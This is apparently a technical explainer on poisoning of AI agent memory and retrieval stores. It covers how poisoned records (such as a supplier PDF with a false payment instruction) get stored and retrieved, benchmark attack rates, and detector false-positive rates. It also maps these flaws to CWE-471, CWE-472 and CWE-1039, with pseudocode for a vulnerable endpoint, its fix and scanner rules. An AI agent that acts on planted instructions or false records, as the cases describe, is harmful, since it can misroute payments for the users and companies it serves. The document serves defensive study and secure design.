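# Detecting poisoned data and models in agent memory and retrieval stores, and the weakness classes CWE-1039, CWE-471 and CWE-472

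## How do agent memory and retrieval stores work, and what counts as poisoning them?

A large language model answers from what training stored in its weights and from its context, the text it is given with a request. The context is limited in size and starts out empty in every new session, so developers attach stores that persist between sessions. A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents, such as a company's manuals. Software fetches passages from it and adds them to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Agent memory consists of records that an AI agent (a language model with tools for sending mail, running code or paying invoices) writes during its work and reads again in later sessions. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes the same distinction between a corpus, which the agent reads, and a memory, which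 it writes.

Text from outsiders gets into both agent memory and retrieval stores. A poisoned entry is a stored record that an attacker has placed or altered to change what the system later says or does. Three entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, help explain how this becomes possible: CWE-1039, CWE-471 and CWE-472. A poisoned entry passes through the same steps as a harmless one, so this section first explains how a store normally works.

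### One entry from arrival to action

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 310 memory attacks, gives an example in which an attacker puts a payment instruction into a supplier's onboarding PDF and describes it as a temporary procedure, valid through June 30. On May 30, a user asks the agent to review the document. The agent stores the payment details as a supplier preference but leaves out the expiry date. On July 13, it processes an invoice, finds the stored preference and routes the payment to an obsolete account.

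The attacker needed no password for any of this. Emails, web pages, shared files and tool outputs all enter the same context, so anyone who can send or publish one of them can put text there. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with this limited access, who cannot read the memory, change the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) or pose as the user.

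Next, a person or program must select the text for storage. For a document collection, this is anyone allowed to upload files, or the import software. Dash and colleagues distinguish four routes into agent memory. The text can explicitly instruct the agent to remember something, and the agent stores what the instruction dictates. The system prompt can include a standing policy to keep whatever seems relevant to the model. When the context fills up or the session ends, the model may condense the whole history into lasting notes. After finishing a task, the agent may turn its steps into a reusable procedure. On the last three routes the model chooses the wording, so an outsider can influence the record without dictating it.

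Long texts are stored in chunks. The OpenClaw agent's built-in memory, in the configuration that Chen and colleagues tested, splits documents into chunks of 400 tokens (words or fragments of words) with an overlap of 80, so that a short sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one chunk. Splitting can do the same damage as careless summarising, because a rule and an expiry date several paragraphs below it may end up in different chunks. An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Because the model computes these numbers from the text, whoever wrote the text indirectly chooses them.

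The store keeps the text, its embedding and some metadata, such as the user's identifier and the time of writing. Mem0, a memory layer between an application and its model, puts facts and metadata in an SQL database and embeddings in a vector database, which returns the entries closest to a query. The application supplies the identifiers. Administrators and any program that holds the database credentials can write to the store directly. In some systems, new entries also change old ones. A-MEM, one of the memory systems Chen and colleagues tested, looks up five neighbours for each new note and lets a model revise their links and metadata.

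When a query arrives weeks later, the store returns the entries that match it best, and the application decides which of them go into the prompt. Shen and colleagues point out that in the standard pattern, only a record's text goes into the prompt, while its timestamp and its status (current or revoked) stay in the database. The model reads the text, plans and calls its tools.

An agent's actions can also add records to its memory. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, describe an agent that retrieves records of past successes and imitates them. If the new task counts as a success, the agent appends the new request and the steps it took to the same memory. A bad record can therefore lead the agent to write another like it.

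Some agents load memory without a query. Hermes, another agent in both benchmarks, loads its small memory files into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw searches only when the model calls the search tool. When Dash and colleagues ran both agents on GPT-OSS-120B, 64.7% of the malicious records that had entered memory influenced a later session on Hermes, compared with 17.4% on OpenClaw, averaged over the attack classes. They attribute the gap largely to Hermes's automatic loading.

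### How a store chooses what to return

The usual measure of closeness between a query q and an entry d is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Top-k retrieval computes this value for the entries, sorts them by it and returns the k highest.

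In a simple example, each embedding has only two numbers and the query is (1, 0). The store holds two legitimate entries and one from an attacker. All the vectors have length 1, so the denominator is 1.

| Entry | Calculation | Similarity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, (0.6, 0.8) | 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Legitimate, (0.8, 0.6) | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Attacker's, (0.96, 0.28) | 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 | 0.96 | 1 |

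With k = 1 the model receives only the attacker's text, and with k = 2 it also receives one legitimate entry, in second place. A minimum similarity of 0.35, for example, would change nothing, since all three entries meet it. Real embeddings are longer (1,536 numbers in the Mem0 set-up that Chen and colleagues used), but the arithmetic is the same.

The formula has no term for who wrote an entry, when, or whether it is true. *The Price of Safety* (2026) states that retrieval ranks by similarity and never checks trust. This causes problems even without an attacker. Shen and colleagues loaded five memory systems with a withdrawn company policy and its replacement. Two systems returned both records, and in every scenario they ranked the withdrawn policy above the current one. Agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

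Many stores add keyword matching to similarity search. OpenClaw's index, as tested, weights meaning at 0.7 and keywords at 0.3 and returns at most six results. The agent that Srivastava and He attacked combines the top k entries by keywords with the top k by cosine similarity. This makes an attack easier because an entry has to rank high on only one of the two lists. A metadata filter can limit a search to one user's records, as Mem0 advises. The filter excludes poison in other users' records, but the ranking still doesn't distinguish poisoned entries from legitimate ones within the records searched.

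### Stores that keep the text and systems that rewrite it

A plain vector store keeps what it receives. In many memory systems, a language model reads the incoming messages and writes the record to be stored. OpenSearch, a search engine, offers both options. Its "raw message memory" holds the unprocessed message, and its "fact memory" holds what a model extracted from it. Mem0 extracts by default, so "I prefer aisle seats" becomes a statement about the user, but one setting makes it store the raw text instead.

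How much power the model has over older records varies between products and between versions of the same product. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) described a design in which the model compares each new fact with similar stored ones and picks one of four operations: add, update, delete, or do nothing. The model deletes memories that new information contradicts, so a false message could in principle remove a true record. According to Mem0's current documentation page, *Add Memory*, new memories no longer overwrite or delete existing ones. The true record then survives next to the false one, and which of them the model reads depends on the ranking. Documentation is a weak guide here, because Shen and colleagues found that several projects handled outdated records differently from what their own papers or manuals described.

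Rewriting text before saving it to memory gives a little protection against poisoning, but only by accident. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent malicious emails and calendar invitations to agents with five different memory architectures. On average, the malicious content reached memory in about 98% of trials. The only systems below 100% were Mem0 and ExpeL, which both transform text before saving it and sometimes lost the malicious part in doing so. Nothing in particular makes the transformation drop malicious text rather than useful text, and in the supplier example it dropped the safeguard.

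A summariser that is authorised to rewrite memory can also turn a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*. They cite an experiment in which stored notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had, and agents relied on the claim less after the experimenters edited the notes.

The main consequence for detection is that searching memory for the attacker's exact words can find nothing, because the stored record may share no sentence with the text that caused it. Both benchmarks therefore use a separate language model to judge whether a record carries the malicious meaning. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the judge model agreed with one human annotator on 90.6% of 500 verdicts and with another on 91.8%, so the benchmark's own verdicts may be wrong in nearly one case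 in ten.

### Four kinds of attack

Writers on AI security use "poisoning" and "injection" loosely. Four attacks need keeping apart, since they corrupt different things and call for different repairs.

| Attack | What the attacker corrupts | When | Whom it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that ends with the session | The current context | While the agent works on the task | The user of that session | Discard the context; actions already taken remain |
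| Poisoned retrieval document | A document in the collection | At upload or on a later edit, before the query | Everyone whose queries retrieve it | Remove the document with all its chunks and embeddings |
| Poisoned memory record | A record in the agent's memory | In an earlier session | Every user whose sessions read that memory | Delete the record and everything derived from it |
| Model poisoned in training | The model's weights | Before deployment | Potentially everyone who uses the model | Replace or retrain the model |

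A prompt injection (top row) has to be in the context each time it is to work, whereas memory poisoning (third row), as Dash and colleagues stress, needs only one successful write. The same text can do both. An instruction hidden in an email is a prompt injection when the agent reads it, and if the agent also saves it, the poisoned record remains after the session ends. Srivastava and He found that the effect of their planted records lasted until someone purged the memory.

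Poisoned memories are harder to purge than poisoned documents. Lin and colleagues list the places where one item can leave derivatives, including raw dialogue logs, summaries, vector indexes, learned lessons and shared stores. Deleting the visible entry may leave behind a summary that is just as easy to retrieve.

The bottom row covers harm that cleaning the store cannot fix. OWASP, a software security foundation, describes this harm in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in its list of the top risks for language-model applications. The entry includes backdoors, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. It also groups pre-training, fine-tuning and "embedding" data together, which blurs the table's distinctions slightly, because embedding and storing a false document does not change the model's weights. One countermeasure it lists is to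 keep user-supplied information in a vector database, where operators can correct it without retraining. This simplifies repair, but outsiders can write to such a store more easily than to a training set.

The withdrawn company policy is stale, not poisoned, however much harm it does, because the organisation wrote it and no attacker tampered with it. It therefore belongs in none of the four rows.

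### Success rates and false alarms

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack produced the result the attacker wanted, but researchers disagree about which result that is. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the malicious instruction is in memory. They separately report a retrieval success rate, the share of those writes that influenced a later session. For one attack class on OpenClaw, the attack success rate is 67.89% and the retrieval success rate is 13.79%, so the attack influenced a later session in about 9% of trials. On Hermes, the same class has a similar attack success rate (76%) but influenced a later session in about 70% of trials.

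An attack's success rate also depends on whether the denominator is all cases or only those in which memory was poisoned. In one configuration that Chen and colleagues tested, 298 of 310 cases left malicious content in memory and 183 led to the harmful consequence, which is 61% of the poisoned cases or 59% of all cases. The two rates are close because most writes succeeded, but they differ widely when few do.

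Evaluating a detector requires both its true positive rate, the share of poisoned entries it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless entries it wrongly flags. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on memory-poisoning texts. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its judge, had the best balance, with a true positive rate of 67.67% and a false positive rate of 1%. DataFilter flagged 23% of the malicious texts and 53.33% of the harmless ones, which is worse than random guessing.

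Poisoned entries are presumably rare in most stores, so a detector's false positive rate often determines whether it is usable. Suppose a store holds 100,000 entries, ten of them poisoned, and a detector matches PromptArmor's rates, including its 1% false positive rate. It would find about seven of the poisoned entries and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged entries would be poisoned.

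### Static and runtime detection

Static detection examines an artefact (source code, a stored entry or a model file) without running the agent on it. Runtime detection examines what happens while the agent retrieves entries, reasons and acts. *The Price of Safety* sorts defences into write-time, read-time and act-time, which roughly fits this division. A check on a candidate record by itself before storage is static, even if a language model performs it or the agent is running at the time. Checks on query results or on a tool call before it is sent are runtime checks. Torres and colleagues built one of each: a policy for deciding which records to save, and a filter that compares every retrieved record with the current query and drops suspicious ones.

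A static check can examine a stored entry, but not the future query, the other entries that will be retrieved with it or the model's reaction to them. Chen and colleagues' averages over 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model show how much this matters. Malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases, the agent recalled it in 76.1% and adopted it in 53.7%, and the attack ran through to its harmful consequence in 50.3%. A perfect inspection of the stores would have found the malicious content in all of the 84.2%, including about 34 percentage points where it did no harm in the case's single later task, though it might have done harm in another.

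Runtime detection, by contrast, can establish that the agent retrieved an entry and followed it, but only for queries that somebody makes. A poisoned record that those queries don't retrieve produces nothing to observe. Days or weeks can also pass between the write and the agent's action, and Lin and colleagues conclude that a detector confined to a single turn of the conversation cannot observe both.

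## What do CWE-1039, CWE-471 and CWE-472 describe, and how do they arise in a memory store?

Poisoning is an attack, whereas an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes a mistake in design or code that can make an attack possible. A CVE record identifies one occurrence of such a mistake in one product. Someone who finds that outsiders can change what an agent remembers therefore has to work out which mistake allowed this before choosing a CWE number. This is hard for agent memory because CWE-471, CWE-472 and CWE-1039 each cover only part of the problem.

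MITRE arranges weaknesses at four levels. Pillars are the most abstract and serve as themes for everything below them. Classes are more specific but still independent of any language or technology. Bases are specific enough to suggest methods of detection and prevention. Variants concern one type of product or language. MITRE prefers Bases for mapping, which means assigning a CWE number to a concrete vulnerability.

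### MITRE's definitions

MITRE's *CWE-471*, Modification of Assumed-Immutable Data, applies to a product that "does not properly protect an assumed-immutable element from being modified by an attacker". The weakness arises when the rest of the program relies on data never changing, but an attacker can change it. Most of MITRE's examples come from the web, such as cookies and hidden form fields, but a note on the same page describes a case closer to agent memory. A program correctly validates some data and keeps it, a fault elsewhere overwrites that data, and the program then acts on the unvalidated replacement.

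A hidden form field is a value that the server writes into a web page and that the browser sends back without displaying it. Anyone who edits the request can change the value. MITRE's *CWE-472*, External Control of Assumed-Immutable Web Parameter, covers web applications that don't sufficiently verify "inputs that are assumed to be immutable but are actually externally controllable". In MITRE's code example, an application reads an account number from a hidden field and loads whichever account has that number. MITRE also mentions a real case in which attackers read other people's messages by changing a message number. CWE-472 is a child of CWE-471, meaning that it describes a narrower case of the same mistake.

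MITRE's *CWE-1039* is named Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism. It covers products that use machine learning or a similar mechanism to recognise complex inputs as a particular concept or category. A product has this weakness if it fails to detect or handle inputs that someone has altered or built in a way that "causes the mechanism to detect a different, incorrect concept". MITRE's examples include a road sign that an attacker alters so that a self-driving car misreads it, and a prompt that gets a chatbot past its safety rules. MITRE explains that a misclassification becomes a vulnerability when the product bases a security-critical decision on it.

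| Entry | Level | Parents | MITRE's mapping advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-471 | Base | CWE-664, Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime | Allowed |
| CWE-472 | Base | CWE-471; CWE-642, External Control of Critical State Data | Allowed |
| CWE-1039 | Class | CWE-693, Protection Mechanism Failure; CWE-697, Incorrect Comparison | Allowed after careful review |

Mapping a weakness to CWE-1039 requires review because the entry is a Class with no Bases below it. MITRE acknowledges that this part of the hierarchy lacks detail and asks mappers to look for the original mistake first, though they may use CWE-1039 if they find nothing better. The entry's place in the hierarchy is also provisional, since MITRE notes that it might belong next to CWE-704, incorrect type conversion.

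These definitions predate CWE 5.0, which MITRE released on October 28, 2026. MITRE's list of changes from version 4.20 includes the descriptions of all three entries, so a formal vulnerability report should quote the current text.

### A save-memory endpoint with all three weaknesses

Suppose several companies, called tenants, use the same AI assistant, which keeps all their memories in one store. To save a text, the web page sends it to an endpoint (an address where the server accepts requests) along with a tenant ID, a label for the text's source and a record ID.

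```
function save_memory(request):
    text      = request.text
    tenant_id = request.tenant_id      # hidden field in the web page
    source    = request.source         # "handbook" or "user"
    id        = request.record_id

    if source == "handbook" or classifier(text) == "safe":
        store.put(id, tenant_id, source, text, embed(text))
```

The classifier is a model that labels texts as safe or unsafe. The `put` operation creates a record, or replaces the existing one if the ID is already in use. Reviewers at each company approve important records, and the application keeps the IDs of approved records in a separate list.

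A company called North has approved record 17, which contains a supplier's bank account number. Someone with an ordinary login at another company, South, sends a request with North's tenant ID, the label "handbook", the record ID 17 and text containing a different account number. The label makes the function skip the classifier, and `put` replaces the text. The list of approvals contains only IDs, so record 17 remains approved. When North's assistant next looks up the supplier, it receives the attacker's text as an approved record.

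A memory store has the CWE-472 weakness when it accepts the tenant ID and the source label from the request. The developer assumed that only their page would fill in these fields. A tenant filter at search time does not prevent this attack, because it filters on the tenant ID that the attacker set.

Letting `put` replace an approved text is CWE-471. This weakness would remain even if the tenant ID were correct. Because the approval applies to an ID whose text can change, an employee of North who has no right to approve anything could rewrite record 17, and the new text would keep the approval that a reviewer gave to the old one.

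CWE-1039 arises from the classifier. Without the "handbook" shortcut, every text has to pass the classifier before it reaches the store. An attacker can then try to write a text that the classifier labels safe but whose meaning to the assistant is harmful. The same applies to a model that decides whether a text is relevant enough to keep.

Other analysts could reasonably classify the same code under CWE-639, Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key, or CWE-862, Missing Authorization. Both describe the forged tenant ID at least as well as CWE-472 does, since the server never checks whether the sender may write to North's memory. CWE-472 emphasizes the developer's false assumption about the field, while CWE-862 emphasizes the missing check, but the repair is the same.

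### The corrected endpoint

```
function save_memory(request):
    session = authenticate(request)      # stops if the login is invalid
    text    = request.text
    status  = "unreviewed"
    if classifier(text) != "safe":
        status = "held"

    store.insert(                        # fails if the ID already exists
        id        = new_id(),
        tenant_id = session.tenant_id,
        source    = session.user_id,
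        text      = text,
        embedding = embed(text),
        status    = status)

function approve(request, id):
    session = authenticate(request)
    require session.role == "reviewer"
    require store.get(id).tenant_id == session.tenant_id
    store.set_status(id, "approved")
```

The server now takes the tenant and the author from the session it set up when the user logged in. For CWE-472, MITRE recommends treating all input as malicious and accepting only values that conform strictly to a specification. That advice suits fields the server can't fill in itself, but it can fill in these two, so the safest thing is to stop reading them from the request. SiteShadow's *CWE-472 External Control of Assumed-Immutable Data*, a page from a company that makes a code scanner, also advises this and tells developers to look up roles and permissions on the server. Handbook texts should enter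 the store through a separate import job with its own login, and ordinary users can no longer claim the handbook label.

The function gives each text a new ID and never overwrites an existing record. A correction becomes a new record, which a reviewer approves before withdrawing the old one. Storing approvals by ID is now harmless because the text stored under an ID stays the same. However, an administrator or a program with the database password can still bypass the function and change the text directly. For such cases, MITRE recommends integrity checks that reveal unauthorised changes.

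The new code only partly addresses CWE-1039. It limits what an attacker gains by misleading the classifier, which can hold a record back but can't approve one, but it doesn't make the classifier harder to mislead. A text that gets past the classifier is marked "unreviewed", and search can still return it. The code that reads the store therefore has to leave out held records and refuse a payment unless the account comes from an approved record. Even then, an unreviewed text can affect answers and choices that no such rule protects. MITRE's suggestions include training the model on manipulated inputs, combining several models, and passing uncertain cases to a human or to fallback software. These measures make the mechanism more robust, but none guarantees that it will recognise every constructed input.

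### Poison that needs none of the three mistakes

Suppose an employee of North logs in under their own name and saves a false account number for the supplier, and a busy reviewer approves it. The corrected code works as intended, since the tenant and author are right and no existing record changes. None of the three weaknesses describes this case, in which someone with permission saved a false record. CWE-472 doesn't apply because nobody tampered with a parameter, and CWE-471 doesn't apply because nobody altered stored data. CWE-1039 would require the classifier to mistake one category for another, but it only looks for unsafe text and can't check the account number against the supplier's real one.

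The attacker behind the supplier's PDF didn't need a login, because the agent wrote the record itself. The malicious emails and invitations that Torres and colleagues tested got into memory in much the same way. Checking tenant IDs and forbidding overwrites would not have stopped these writes, because the agents were doing the job their developers gave them. CWE-471 and CWE-472 describe a conventional attack on a database that happens to hold an agent's memories, and most of the attacks in recent research on agent memory work without it.

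CWE-472 is also hard to apply to agents that save their own memories. When a language model calls a `save_memory` tool, it generates the arguments. If they include the tenant ID or the source label, an email in the model's context may influence that value. The developer has made the same false assumption as in the web example, but there is no web form and arguably no web parameter. SiteShadow's page title uses "data" where MITRE's uses "web parameter", and that wider reading covers the tool call. A developer who gets a CWE-472 finding from a scanner should check which reading the scanner's maker uses.

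Identical storage code can have CWE-471 in one application but not in another, because the weakness exists only if some part of the application treats a record, such as a spending limit or an approved account, as fixed. In A-MEM and the original Mem0 design, older records are meant to change, so a harmful change to one isn't CWE-471 by itself.

It is unclear whether CWE-1039 covers retrieval itself. An attacker can get a text to the top of the results by writing it so that its embedding lies close to a likely query. On a strict reading, this is not a recognition mechanism detecting the wrong concept, because the similarity calculation is correct and an embedding model doesn't sort texts into categories. A second model that labels each retrieved passage relevant or irrelevant comes much closer to the definition. MITRE includes chatbots and large language models among the affected technologies,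 which supports a broader reading. But if every text that misleads a language model counts, CWE-1039 covers almost any manipulation of an AI system, and developers would learn little from the classification about what to repair.

### Entries about misplaced trust

Other entries in the catalogue describe a product relying on data it shouldn't. CWE-1427 was written for language models, and the other four in the table are older and more general.

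| Entry | The mistake | A case where it fits | A case where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting | The product builds prompts in which the model can't tell outside text from the developer's instructions | A stored text contains a command, and the model obeys it | A stored text contains a false fact, which the model takes as information |
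| CWE-345, Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity | The product doesn't properly check where data comes from or whether it is genuine | The import software files a document as the supplier's without checking the sender | The real supplier sends a false document |
| CWE-349, Acceptance of Extraneous Untrusted Data With Trusted Data | The product accepts untrusted data that comes along with trusted data and treats both as trusted | Text from a web page enters the prompt with the same standing as reviewed records | The false record comes from a trusted author |
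| CWE-501, Trust Boundary Violation | The product mixes trusted and untrusted data in one structure | One index holds customer emails and company policies without marking which is which | The product separates them, but a false text arrives on the trusted side |
| CWE-807, Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision | A protection mechanism depends on an input that an attacker can change | The payment check passes because the account appears in an unreviewed memory | The false memory changes an answer but no security decision |

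CWE-1427 seems the most obvious class for a poisoned entry that contains an instruction. Its parent is CWE-77, command injection, in which outside text becomes part of a command. CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a page on which Luxembourg's computer incident response centre combines MITRE's entry with matching CVE records, mentions retrieval-augmented generation and recommends treating any external source that may contain untrusted data as potentially malicious. According to MITRE's mapping guidance, however, the root cause may be a different weakness if the core problem is that the product built prompts from third-party sources it should never have trusted, as can happen with indirect prompt injection. In an indirect injection, the model reads the instruction in a document or web page, which is the usual way for poison to enter a store.

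The guidance also says that jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its safety rules, may need a different CWE number. CWE-1039 could apply, but MITRE's entry for it treats jailbreaks and prompt injection as the same thing, so the boundary between CWE-1039 and CWE-1427 is unclear in MITRE's text.

CVE-2026-123653, published on November 6, 2026, shows how one analyst dealt with this in DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source agent. The flaw is in the `discoverDocs` function in `internal/memory/doc.go`. It affects versions up to 2.52.0 and was fixed in 2.53.0. VulDB, a vulnerability database authorised to issue CVE numbers, assigned both CWE-1427 and CWE-349. The pair matches MITRE's guidance well because CWE-1427 describes how the prompt was put together and CWE-349 describes the acceptance of untrusted material as trusted. An attacker can exploit the flaw remotely, but a user has to do something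 first. VulDB rates it as medium severity (6.3 out of 10 under CVSS 3.1).

By contrast, a record published five days later lists only CWE-1427. In OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, logged-in users could send the chat assistant a message that made it reveal its hidden system prompt. The hostile text came directly from the user, not from a third-party source, so there was no reason to add CWE-349.

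CWE-471 also occurs in software that can serve as a retrieval store. CIRCL's *CWE 471* includes a record for Neo4j, a graph database, whose versions 5.0.0 to 5.18 mishandled privileges that administrators had marked as immutable. An attacker already needed administrator access, and the flaw put access rights at risk, not the facts in the database. The record doesn't describe poisoned entries, though someone who could alter access rights could then plant them. MITRE's example for CWE-1039, a biometric login that attackers could pass with manipulated data, is also not closely related to agent memory.

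CWE-349 describes the case of the supplier's PDF better than CWE-471, CWE-472 or CWE-1039, because the agent trusted an outsider's text as if it were a company record. The case of the employee who wrote the false account number is harder to classify. The employee's identity was genuine, they had permission to write the record, and a reviewer approved it, so none of the entries in the table fits well. Perhaps none should, because if the product did everything its owner specified, the failure lies in how the company reviews its records.

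### MITRE's lists for AI products

MITRE published its first view dedicated to AI weaknesses, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, with CWE 4.20 in April 2026. The view contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in the catalogue and sorts them into two overlapping groups.

MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* has four members: CWE-1039, CWE-1427, CWE-1426 (failure to validate a generative model's output) and CWE-1434 (badly chosen settings for running a model). MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* has 16, including path traversal, command injection, missing authorisation and all the AI-specific entries except CWE-1039. Neither group contains CWE-471, CWE-472 or any of the four general entries on misplaced trust.

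CWE-471 and CWE-472 can still apply even though they are absent from MITRE's AI view, which collects weaknesses that are unique to AI products or common in them. MITRE tells mappers to consider whether a flaw is a general weakness that happens to be in AI software, as the overwritten record 17 is. However, someone who works only from MITRE's AI lists won't find either class.

MITRE lists CWE-471 and CWE-472 as parent and child but links neither to CWE-1039. The grouping of all three has no known publisher and is best described as a practitioners' mapping. It has some use as a checklist, since reviewers can use it to remember to check the request fields, the stored records and the classifiers. However, it has no official standing as a classification of poisoning, and it omits the CWE entries on misplaced trust that fit the most common attacks better.

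This is difficult partly because CWE lists mistakes, and "data poisoning" names an attack, so it can't simply become an entry. In a note on the research gap, MITRE writes that, as of version 4.20, common attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses. Much of the latest research describes attacks or the design of AI systems instead of the mistakes involved. MITRE adds that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities come down to ordinary weaknesses found in most kinds of software. To write an entry for data poisoning, someone would first have to identify a mistake that all poisonable stores have in common, and there may not be just one, as the PDF and the overwritten record show.

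MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports that CWE 5.0 changed the catalogue's structure and added 16 weaknesses. MITRE now calls its categories "groupings", because people kept confusing categories with Classes. Entries can also include life-cycle phases specific to AI. For instance, CWE-1427 now includes training as a phase in which the weakness can arise, if training doesn't account for malicious inputs. MITRE can also use a new relationship called "Overlaps" to mark entries that partly cover the same weakness, and CWE-1039 and CWE-1427 would be natural candidates.

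MITRE's comparison of versions 4.20 and 5.0 lists each relationship change under both entries involved. It lists none for CWE-471, so that entry is still the parent of CWE-472 and still outside the AI groupings. The relationships of CWE-472 did change, as did those of the general AI grouping. Anyone classifying a poisoning flaw now should therefore search version 5.0, including its new entries, before using one of the older numbers. Organisations whose tools can't yet read the new format can use CWE 4.21, which MITRE released on the same day with parallel content.

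### How OWASP classes the risk

OWASP's lists rank risks to a whole application, so they can include poisoning as a risk without identifying the coding mistake behind it. In the 2025 list for language-model applications, poisoned data belongs under LLM04, and retrieval stores have a separate entry, LLM08, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. The closest match for a poisoned memory record is ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, in OWASP's list for agents.

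OWASP's older list for web applications, from 2021, has no entry on memory, but it includes the mistake behind record 17. MITRE places CWE-471 in that list's category A03, Injection. The same flaw in `save_memory` could therefore be correctly classed as injection in a web security report and as memory poisoning in an agent security report. A manager can use the OWASP label to see what kind of harm to expect. A developer also needs the CWE number, because ASI06 covers a forged tenant ID, an overwritten record and an agent that accepted a PDF's contents as true, which all need different fixes.

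### Should a poisoned model have a CVE record?

A CVE record works best for a flaw that has a product, a range of affected versions and a fix, like the one in DeepSeek-Reasonix. A single poisoned record in North's store has none of these. It is an incident at one company, and nobody else has anything to patch, although the code that let the record in may well warrant a CVE.

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE, CWE and the US National Vulnerability Database suit static flaws in code but don't account for vulnerabilities that emerge from a model's behaviour or the quality of its training data. It calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also places model poisoning outside the scope of traditional catalogues such as CVE.

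NVIDIA argues that CVE records belong to applications and frameworks, not models. There is a good practical case for this, because the same weights may be harmless in a program that only drafts text but dangerous in one that can pay invoices, and the second program's developer can add a check without changing the model. The CVE Program hasn't excluded AI, and in February 2025 it published guidance on assigning identifiers to AI-related vulnerabilities, which MITRE cites in its notes on the AI groups. By mid-November 2026, CIRCL listed 29 records under CWE-1427. The two described above, for DeepSeek-Reasonix and OpsTree REMS, both name an application and its versions, which is consistent with NVIDIA's position.

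However, MITRE's account of weaknesses doesn't settle the matter in NVIDIA's favour. MITRE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether it results from design, code, configuration or data, and a backdoor trained into a model is insecure behaviour that results from data. Such a model has a name and a version, like any software package, and the remedy is to replace it. If thousands of developers had downloaded the model and only applications could have CVE records, each developer would need a separate record for the same backdoor, and those who hadn't yet noticed it would have no shared identifier to search for.

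## What can a scan of the source code find?

The forged tenant ID and the overwritten record 17 come from mistakes in a dozen lines of `save_memory`. Static application security testing, in which a program reads the source code, can find such mistakes before anyone uses the assistant. Taint analysis is the form of this testing that best suits memory stores. It traces whether data from an untrusted source can reach a sensitive operation unchecked.

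### Following the tenant ID to the store

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, dates taint analysis back to the 1970s. An analyser labels each value with its origin and copies the label whenever the program copies or combines the value. It reports a violation if a value with an untrusted label reaches a sensitive operation (a sink) without first passing a check (a sanitiser). On the faulty `save_memory`, this takes four steps:

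1. Source: anyone can edit a request, so the analyser labels every field of `request` as tainted.
2. Propagation: the line `tenant_id = request.tenant_id` copies the label to a local variable. The next lines do the same for the source label and the record ID.
3. Checks: the `if` line examines only `source` and `text`. Nothing compares `tenant_id` with the sender's login, so the label stays.
4. Sink: `store.put` receives the tainted tenant ID and source label, and the analyser reports the path with its line numbers.

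The text itself takes a more complicated route, because the "handbook" label lets it skip the classifier. An analyser can find this only if it follows the two branches separately. If it merges them, it finds a call to the classifier before the write and may count the text as checked.

Somebody also has to declare the sources and sinks. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) points out that analysers rely on such declarations, while real projects often have undocumented or framework-specific entry points. A scanner with no rule for `store.put` won't report even an obvious mistake in a call to it. A declaration can be as short as the one-line comment in the example on the *TaintedLlmPrompt* page for Psalm, a PHP analyser. The comment marks a function's `$prompt` argument as a sink, and Psalm then warns when user input can reach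 it. That rule protects the model's prompt, so it wouldn't catch the tenant ID, which goes straight to the store.

### Three rules for memory code

A team that runs its own memory store could give its scanner these rules:

```
RULE 1: client-controlled identity
  sources:  every field of request
  trusted:  the result of authenticate(request)
  sinks:    the id, tenant_id and source arguments
            of store.put and store.insert
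  report:   any path from a source to a sink

RULE 2: overwrite without a version check
  match:    any call that replaces a record's text
  report:   the call, if it passes no expected version

RULE 3: search without a tenant filter
  match:    any call to store.search
  report:   the call, unless it filters on session.tenant_id
```

Rule 1 is taint analysis. Its second line is needed because `authenticate` takes the request as input, so an analyser that carries taint through function calls would otherwise label the session's tenant ID as tainted and flag the corrected code too. The text is not among the sinks because the endpoint is meant to store what users write.

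Rule 2 flags writes that lack a version argument. This argument gives the version of the record that the caller has read, and the store rejects the write if the record has changed since. The rule would flag the `put` that replaced record 17. However, an employee who reads the record first can supply the right version number, so a version check removes CWE-471 only if the approval also specifies the version it applies to. The rule would also raise false alarms on memory systems that revise old records by design.

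Rule 3 raises false alarms on handbooks that all tenants are meant to share, and on any search whose filter is in another file. *λ_A* (2026) measured the effect of reading additional files in a related case, a checker for agent configuration files. The checker's precision, the share of its findings that were real, was 54% when it read only those files and 96% when it also read the accompanying Python code.

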